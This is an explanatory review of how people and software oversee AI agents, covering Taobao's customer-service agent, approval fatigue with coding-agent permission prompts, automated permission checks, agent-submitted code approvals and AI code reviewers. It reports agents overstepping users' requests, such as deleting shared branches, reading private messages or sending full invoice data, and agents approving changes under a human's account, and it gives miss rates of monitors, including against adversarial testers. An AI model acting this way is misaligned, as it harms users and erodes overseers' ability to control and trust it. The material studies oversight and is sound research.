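In 2024, about 38,000 remote gig workers handled customer service for Taobao, typically with about three chats open at once. That year, Taobao first tested an assistant that suggested messages for workers to send (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026), then in May developed an agent that wrote to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who supervised this agent with 345 who did not.

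At Alibaba, software sorted incoming chats by whether the agent could attempt them. Those it could attempt involved standard problems, most often with payments. The agent looked at the customer's order and earlier chats, asked questions and followed Alibaba's standard procedures to propose a solution. Alibaba also assigned a worker to each of these chats, who could watch it on a dedicated screen and remained responsible for completing it. The same workers handled all other chats from start to finish.

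Monitoring software passed a chat from the agent to the worker when it detected that the customer was frustrated or wanted something the agent couldn't do. The worker could also take over without waiting for an alert. Either way, the worker then had to finish the chat. In one example from the paper, a customer complained that a refund was smaller than the price they had paid, and the agent replied that there was no issue with the refund. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

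Alibaba paid workers per chat and multiplied the pay by a quality bonus. For chats suitable for the AI agent, supervisors received the same amount whether they or the agent finished the chat, and the paper mentions no quality bonus for these chats. If there was none, supervisors had a financial reason to help their other customers first.

The researchers measured how each worker's results changed between the first 14 days of August, when nobody had the agent, and the next 17, when the supervisors had it. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were suitable for the agent. Each supervisor received about 38 suitable chats in those 17 days, or roughly two a day. Supervising the agent was therefore a small addition to a normal job, and the results may not apply to people who supervise agents all day.

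### Faster chats, lower ratings

Wang and colleagues report that suitable chats became 16.8% shorter with the agent. Customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, where the average for all chats was 3.57. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change when the researchers grouped the data by day, but it rose by a statistically significant 2.5 percentage points when they grouped it by hour. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

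The paper's percentages overstate the reductions in duration. The researchers analysed the logarithm of each duration and read the results as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A result of −0.168 means that the duration is multiplied by e^(−0.168), or 0.845, so suitable chats were 15.5% shorter rather than 16.8%. The correction matters more for larger effects. A result of −0.646, which the paper gives as a 64.6% reduction, is a reduction of 48%.

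The agent finished only 35% of the supervised chats on its own. The table compares chats with each kind of ending with similar chats that a worker handled alone.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration, as the paper gives it | Duration, corrected | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software escalated it for a technical reason | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
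| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Software escalated it because of frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

When the request was beyond the agent's abilities, workers rescued the chat but spent some extra time on it. When the customer had become frustrated, the chat took 50% longer and still went worse. Customers also gave much lower ratings to chats the agent finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated.

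These comparisons are weaker than the experiment's overall results because nobody randomised how a chat would end. The researchers matched each supervised chat with a human-handled one by type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the records of the customer and worker, but they couldn't match how the chats went after that. The matched human chats included both calm and angry customers, whereas every chat in the table's last row had gone badly enough to trigger an alert. Some of the damage in that row would therefore appear even if the agent were no worse than a person. Likewise, the chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier than average, which would account for some of the 48% reduction.

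### Why late takeovers went badly

Alerts about customer frustration tended to come late in the chat. The paper's averages imply that these customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the agent before a worker joined, compared with about three in technical escalations and between three and four when workers stepped in unprompted.

Workers also seem to have tried less hard with frustrated customers. After taking over these chats, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten in other escalated chats, and replied slightly more slowly. A language model rated the transcripts and found workers proactive in 44% of these chats and about 57% of the others, but equally empathetic in both. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help.

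Pay can't easily explain why workers who joined a chat late sent fewer messages, since they earned the same for every chat they supervised. But fewer messages may not mean less effort, because the customer may have already supplied the order number and screenshots. Any drop in effort also looks too small to explain a fall of nearly a full point in ratings, and the customer's mood by that stage probably mattered more.

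The researchers conclude that taking over chats earlier protects quality. This is plausible, since chats that workers took over unprompted went better than those escalated because of customer frustration. But workers chose which chats to take over, and Taobao's records don't show how many of those involved an annoyed customer and how many a technical problem. A firmer test would randomly vary how early the software alerts workers.

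Workers took over unprompted in about one chat in eight, while the software escalated more than half. Watching an AI agent closely is hard while answering two or three other customers, so the software's alerts largely determined when a worker stepped in.

### How much work the agent removed

Shorter chats don't necessarily mean less work. The average chat in the study lasted 462 seconds, but the worker was active in it for only 248 of them and spent most of the rest on other customers. An AI agent that replies instantly can therefore shorten a chat without saving the worker the same amount of time. If the agent spends several minutes failing to solve a problem before the chat is escalated, the chat gets longer, but this takes up the worker's time only if they are watching.

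Wang and colleagues don't report how long supervisors were active in the agent's chats, but message counts give a rough estimate. Supervisors sent about 9.8 messages in each chat they took over and none in the 35% that the agent finished alone, so they averaged 6.4 across all supervised chats. The average Taobao chat had 13.8 messages to the customer, so the agent may have reduced the writing staff had to do by a little over half.

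The real saving was probably smaller, because standard problems may take fewer messages than average even without an agent, and supervisors had to monitor chats and read what the agent had written before taking over. Only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the agent, so halving the work on them reduces a worker's total by about 3%, and an agent that never needed help would have saved only about 6%.

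Supervisors appear to have spent some of this time on their other customers. Their chats without the agent became 1.8% shorter, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Supervisors also switched from these chats to other conversations less often and spent six seconds less away from each customer. Wang and colleagues attribute these changes to the work the agent had taken over. The pay scheme is another possible explanation, because supervisors could still earn a quality bonus on these chats.

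A small improvement in 94% of chats can outweigh a large decline in 6%. Weighted by share of chats, the improvement adds about 0.09 points and the decline subtracts about 0.02. The direct estimate for all chats was a gain of 0.055 points, which could be due to chance. Chats overall became about 3% shorter.

Supervisors had as many chats open at once as before, and the paper reports no effect on their hours or on how many chats they completed a day. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can free some of a worker's attention without making service worse overall, but not that Alibaba could have managed with fewer people.

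### Whether supervision should be a separate job

Alibaba had the same workers supervise the agent and handle the chats it couldn't attempt, both at the same time. It could have given these jobs to separate workers. Wang and colleagues think workers who only supervise might notice annoyed customers sooner and be more willing to step in, which would help most where frustration is common or stepping in late does more harm.

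But specialists who no longer handle ordinary chats may lose touch with customers' problems and become less skilled at solving them. Bainbridge had earlier raised the same worry about operators in automated plants. Specialists would also spend their days with customers the agent had failed to help. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, asks who would want to deal with negative emotions all the time, and suggests giving such workers extra training, incentives and recognition. A company that used specialists would also lose the improvement in supervisors' other chats, because specialists wouldn't have any other chats.

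The experiment didn't include specialists, so these are informed guesses. It also provides little evidence about emotional strain, because each supervisor received only about three chats escalated for frustration in 17 days. Workers in the study averaged 40-odd chats a day. A specialist who supervised that many would get three or four frustrated customers a day, along with more than 20 other chats to take over. Training the software to detect frustration earlier might achieve some of the same benefit without creating a separate job, and Wang and colleagues suggest this for workers who do both.

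### What companies announced and what they measured

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) misjudged how much work would remain after it introduced an AI voice bot. In July 2025, it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff because of the bot. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But staff told their union that call volumes were rising, that the bank was offering overtime and that team leaders were having to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

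The bank reversed the cuts in August. In a statement reported in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it admitted that it had not considered everything relevant and that the roles "were not redundant". The union said management had failed to account for the increase in calls continuing for several months.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises for some other reason. Staff would then be busier than before, but less busy than they would have been without the bot. Brunskill, in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*, cites an ABC News report that the bot itself had increased the number of calls, a stronger claim than the union's. Nobody in the dispute seems to have published figures that would settle the question.

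A year later, the bank made much larger cuts. According to Brunskill, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that hundreds of contractors on the bank's chat service, many at a call centre near Johannesburg, had lost their jobs as AI took over their work. The bank told Bloomberg it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in the previous six months. This would fit a pattern in which AI handles simple chats while harder problems reach people by phone, but the bank didn't give that as the reason.

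The bank's main evidence of success is that customers resolved about 85% of self-service messaging interactions within the messaging channel in May 2026. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports this as a chatbot resolving almost nine in ten conversations without help from an employee. Neither figure shows how many customers later phoned about the same problem. This matters because 43% of chats at Taobao led to another contact within a week, even though people handled nearly all of them.

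Still, newer agents could plausibly save far more work than Alibaba's did. Suppose half of Taobao's chats were suitable for an agent, the agent finished 85% of those alone, and workers sent 9.8 messages in each remaining chat, as they did in 2024. Workers would then send about 45% fewer messages. The saving would be smaller if the remaining chats were harder, but a company would still need far fewer people to answer the same number of customers.

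Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of an employer changing its mind. According to CX Dive, Klarna claimed in February 2024 that a chatbot had handled two thirds of its customer service chats, 2.3 million of them, in its first month. Klarna also claimed that the chatbot did the work of 700 people. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Klarna was recruiting people again because relying on AI had led to what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called "lower quality".

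The Tuck School article describes this as Klarna scaling down its AI, but other reports suggest a much smaller change. The new hiring scheme had only two workers when Siemiatkowski announced it, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*. heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that Klarna still had several thousand people in customer service. By November 2025, Klarna was crediting the chatbot with the work of 853 full-time staff and savings of about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

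These numbers could be right. If 700 full-time workers shared 2.3 million chats in a month, each would have about three minutes per chat, compared with the four minutes of active time Taobao's workers needed. But Klarna's figure covers only the work the chatbot took on, not how much time people spent on the cases it passed to them or how many of those customers were already annoyed.

Klarna changed the kind of worker it wanted. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that the company's chatbot still answers most basic questions while a growing number of gig workers take the complex ones. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has compared the arrangement to driving for Uber.

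Surveys suggest that large cuts remain uncommon. In October 2025, 20% of 321 customer service leaders told the research firm Gartner that AI had led them to reduce staff (IT-Online, *Customer service organisations to double tech spend by 2028*, 2026). In a Gartner survey published in November 2026, 21% of 275 leaders said the same (Gibson, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, 2026). Those leaders cut their workforce by 16.7% on average, which works out at about 3.5% across all the organisations surveyed, counting each equally.

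Some employers later find they have cut too many jobs. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* describes a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half. In the survey, 32% said their organisation had eliminated a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for it. Of those, 38% (about 12% of all the managers) said one reason was that they needed more human oversight or quality control than expected. The survey covered many kinds of work besides customer service, and Robert Half earns money when companies hire.

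### Experiments with other agents

An agent can also reduce staff work by changing what the company offers its customers. *When AI Decides*, by Wu, Fang and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with nearly a million customers of a large e-commerce platform. An agent examined evidence about faulty purchases and offered some customers a partial refund while letting them keep the product. The others had to send the product back for a full refund. The agent's offers increased total refunds but reduced processing costs, and customers who received them bought more afterwards, so the platform gained overall. Some customers also showed signs of gaming the system. The researchers' summary gives no figures for staff time, but staff don't have to unpack and inspect products that customers keep.

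Another set of experiments, registered as *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, was due to run from March to October 2026. Hired students play customers with increasingly varied combinations of requests, and either an AI agent or a human worker serves them. The experiments could show which requests a newer agent can handle as well as a person. But they compare the agent with people working on their own, so they won't show how much work the agent creates for a supervisor.

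## Whether approval steps still catch mistakes

Supervisors at Taobao had to notice that a chat was going wrong or wait for an alert. An approval prompt instead makes the agent stop and wait for an answer, but people can answer without reading the request.

### How approval fatigue develops

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Almost every request is harmless, so people who approve without reading rarely face consequences, while reading properly takes time and interrupts their other work. After enough uneventful approvals, people approve requests out of habit, including dangerous ones.

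Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a follow-up survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

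This way of coping is unreliable because people cannot always tell which requests are risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in the script.

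Two problems that can weaken approval steps, automation bias and habituation, are older than AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, and researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Salerno and colleagues review research on security warnings that found habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. The two effects call for different remedies, because showing fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but automation bias can affect even someone's first decision.

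### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people are approving prompts by reflex.

Users may well be approving requests without reading them carefully, but a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous requests will approve 99.9% of all requests. Users who refuse 3% are refusing 30 in 1,000, perhaps because they dislike the agent's approach. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that people were reading less or that the agent was making better requests.

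Anthropic also counts only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off altogether. The approval rate therefore understates the share of actions that nobody questions.

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses, and doctors override most of the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In some of these studies, experts also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. They approved of 84.5% of the overrides in the study with the highest override rate. In another study,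 doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems, but experts approved of just 29.4% of those overrides. Doctors in the first study therefore made about 15 bad overrides per 100 warnings, compared with about 55 in the second, even though they overrode more warnings. The two studies covered different kinds of alert, so doctors in the second may have had harder decisions to make.

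Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. This may be because a plan tells them more than most approval prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative kind, while plans and previews of changes are the most informative. But people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they otherwise liked.

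### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts by showing them one they should refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran.

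Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated permission check, a model that can block an agent's action, and the check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

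If both the testers and the software check had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the check. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked, but only six, or 5%, of those it missed. That is too few to say much about why, but it is a reason not to assume that a person will catch whatever the software doesn't.

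Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate. If the testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still let 874 through. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have recognised the danger.

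The 13.6% figure may not match the rate at which people catch dangerous commands at work. Anthropic commissioned the experiment and published it when announcing that its automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. Developers with a real database to protect might look harder, but they might also be less patient in the middle of a project.

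The planted command was also artificial. A dangerous request in daily work usually arises from the task, so it may look more reasonable than a planted one. It is probably also much rarer than one per session. Both differences would make it harder to catch. But testers who knew the environment was a test may have assumed that nothing they approved could do any damage.

Anthropic's comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. A full comparison would need to include how often each side stopped a safe command. The decline from 17% to 5% compares different testers. Unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, those who had already seen 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

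The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice fits the experiment's results only if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

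### When people are trying to find mistakes

Some evidence suggests that people do better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, and about 35% of players caught all of them. The players were volunteers who knew they were meant to spot dangerous commands, so it is unsurprising that they did better than Anthropic's testers. Even so, two thirds of them approved one particular malicious command although the script it would run was on the screen above the prompt, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*. Their performance also declined during the game, which lasts only 60 seconds.

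Time pressure doesn't explain every missed mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

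Clearer displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that measured only review time and reviewers' confidence would have missed this lack of improvement.

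Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace checking the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

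Knowing about past problems didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, either of which might lead people to hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't show what causes the gap, but it doesn't support the idea that a company can fix careless approvals by telling staff about past incidents.

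People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues also cite records from Claude Code showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who has stopped answering approval prompts may therefore still be paying attention. They seem to watch mostly for misunderstandings, since developers in the survey were more likely to step in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

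### Approvals outside software

Little research has tested approvals in other kinds of work, and most of it uses simulations. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

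The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Only about a fifth let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Another 44 people saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed eight of the legitimate actions. They spent more time on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with eight, but blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem. However, the session lasted about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might still help over a working week.

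More information about each request seems to help, but it has a drawback. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the full invoice data, which someone who sees only the request can't know.

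Eighty volunteers each judged 12 approval requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe, in email, document and purchasing tasks. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and explained how earlier steps led to the request, they approved 24.2%. With a plain list of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information at all. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

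The fullest display took a median of 33 seconds per request, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and stopped about 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. In the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe, the fullest display added less than two minutes of reading for each unsafe action it prevented. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, it would add about 15 hours. By Lijo's reasoning about checking, it would then save time only if an unsafe action wasted more time than that.

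The closest evidence from skilled professionals concerns an AI assistant rather than an agent. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to fix each error properly. Only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, so some doctors must have changed a draft but left the error in. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

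| Who was checking | How many items were bad | Bad items they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Doctors reviewing drafts | 4 of 18 | 25–35% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, fullest display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People caught the smallest share of bad items where those items were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but the pattern fits what Bainbridge reported about watching for rare events. Bad requests are probably rarer still in most real jobs, so the higher figures in the table may overstate what people catch at work. A better test would use real approvals of payments or changes to customer records and independently count the mistakes that got through. No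 such study seems to exist yet.

### What an approval on record proves

All of these experiments assume that a person made the decision. At Bashi AI, a London company that builds credit analysis software, it is often impossible to tell whether a person did. While preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data, the company wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its product. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined whether the company's records could show that.

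Manji is the company's technical lead and manages its two other engineers. Many Claude Code sessions used Manji's GitHub account to write and merge changes and to submit approvals. From October 3 to 16, 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting routine updates by bots. Every one had passed its tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and 57 of those changes also showed signs that an agent had worked on them.

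GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Its records show which account approved which version of a change, and when. Saved transcripts of the agents' sessions show that an agent submitted the approval. Neither source shows who decided to accept the change. Manji made some of the decisions and told an agent to pass them on, and left others to agents, without noting which were which. Manji says the 71 approvals do not show that a human decision was missing in every case.

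The other 192 approvals came from the engineers' accounts, but that doesn't prove that a person read those changes either. One engineer said that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and then the engineer checks their findings and decides whether to approve the change. On October 14, an engineer approved eight linked changes within about ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. An agent may have drafted those reviews, so a manager can no longer take their length as a sign of close reading.

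The case shows that an approval record can prove very little, but it doesn't show that the arrangement let mistakes through. Manji didn't measure whether the 71 changes contained more defects than the rest. The study also covers only one company with three engineers, and Manji both directed the agents and wrote the study. Still, any company whose agents work through employees' accounts could have the same gap in its records. Manji expects an auditor to assume that the technical lead gave these approvals personally, and plans to disclose how they were made. Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts, counting only people's approvals towards the requirement and recording who made each decision.

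The two engineers largely agreed that their reviews helped when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them, such as real financial data or extreme values. One ran a test five times on a change an agent had built and saw it fail three times, although the automatic run had passed "by luck". They said reviewing added little when they only read the code or approved an unchanged version again. The evidence is thin because it comes from two people answering their manager's questions, but it fits *Looks Fine to Me*, in which general checks failed to reveal the hidden defects.

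A useful review can still fail to prevent a mistake if the approval button has no way to record the reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went into the main code without the fix.

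## Whether software can take over the checking

People miss many of the mistakes they are supposed to catch, and Faros found that changes already wait longer for a reviewer at companies that use a lot of AI. Software could replace the person who checks the agent's work, choose which parts a person checks, or make the person's checking easier. Replacing the person saves the most time, but it leaves nobody to notice when the software is wrong.

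### A permission check in place of a person

The best-documented replacement for human checking is the automatic permission check in Claude Code, which blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. According to Anthropic, some actions go ahead without any check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, where a developer can inspect and undo the changes. A model examines most other actions, including commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reconsiders it, reasoning step by step.

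The model works from the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they don't influence the model's decision. The user must have authorised the specific action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete a batch of them from the shared server. The check would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code asks a person to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

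In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates from three tests. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Outside testers also tried to get harmful actions past the check, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

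Most blocks are probably false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the check would block about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with 40 harmless ones, at the March error rates. A false alarm usually takes nobody's time because the agent just tries again, whereas a person who got five false alarms for every real one might stop paying attention.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

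The main doubt is whether the two groups are comparable. Users choose how to work, and some go back to manual approval for their riskiest tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both kinds of checking work equally well.

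Flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, and 63 of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the risk per session is the same. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. But the comparison could also understate the benefit of the automatic check, because agents tend to run for longer with it and so have more time to do damage.

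According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with the check as it did under the previous default. But somebody still has to review what the agent produces. Anthropic reports that business users of the check submit about 25% more pull requests, although this may be because the keenest users were the ones who adopted it. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests to review in the morning. Some of the time people used to spend on approval prompts may therefore move to code review.

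### AI code reviewers

Many teams also use AI to review code. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 public projects from September 2023 to September 2025. Among the comments that drew a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. About a third of the comments were invalid, mostly because the problem didn't exist. Nearly a quarter were reasonable suggestions that the developer didn't want. For example, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that it had been left out of the prototype on purpose.

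These figures don't show how much of CodeRabbit's feedback is noise, because developers replied to only 9% of its comments. Someone who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, and someone who disagrees can ignore it. The model that sorted most of the replies was also instructed to label a reply as a rejection unless it was clearly an acceptance or a discussion. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, so current versions are probably better.

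Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests when only AI tools had commented on them and 68.4% when only people had. The researchers think noisy comments partly explain the difference. In 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. But the researchers identified important problems partly by searching for keywords, and they did not examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. People may also not comment on a change they have already decided to drop. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that related code changes followed more often when people reviewed human-written code than when an AI agent took part in the conversation.

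AI reviewers seem to speed up review in some projects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects. After AI agents began reviewing, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that adopted agents rapidly. Review time did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on an earlier generation of AI reviewers.

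Dividing review time by the number of lines can make review look faster than it is. If a team takes two days to approve 200 lines, the rate is ten days per thousand lines. If it takes two days to approve 400 lines, the rate falls to five, although the wait is the same. Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes.

The researchers found no matching improvement in quality. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one warning sign of poor review, compared with 78% to 94% in most groups that involved AI. However, most of this gap comes from one warning sign, which is that the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's changes. Any project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will show that sign, whether or not more mistakes get through. The researchers did not count the mistakes that got past review.

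It does suggest that people may defer to an AI reviewer. In most reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, an agent summarised the change and a person then replied with a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

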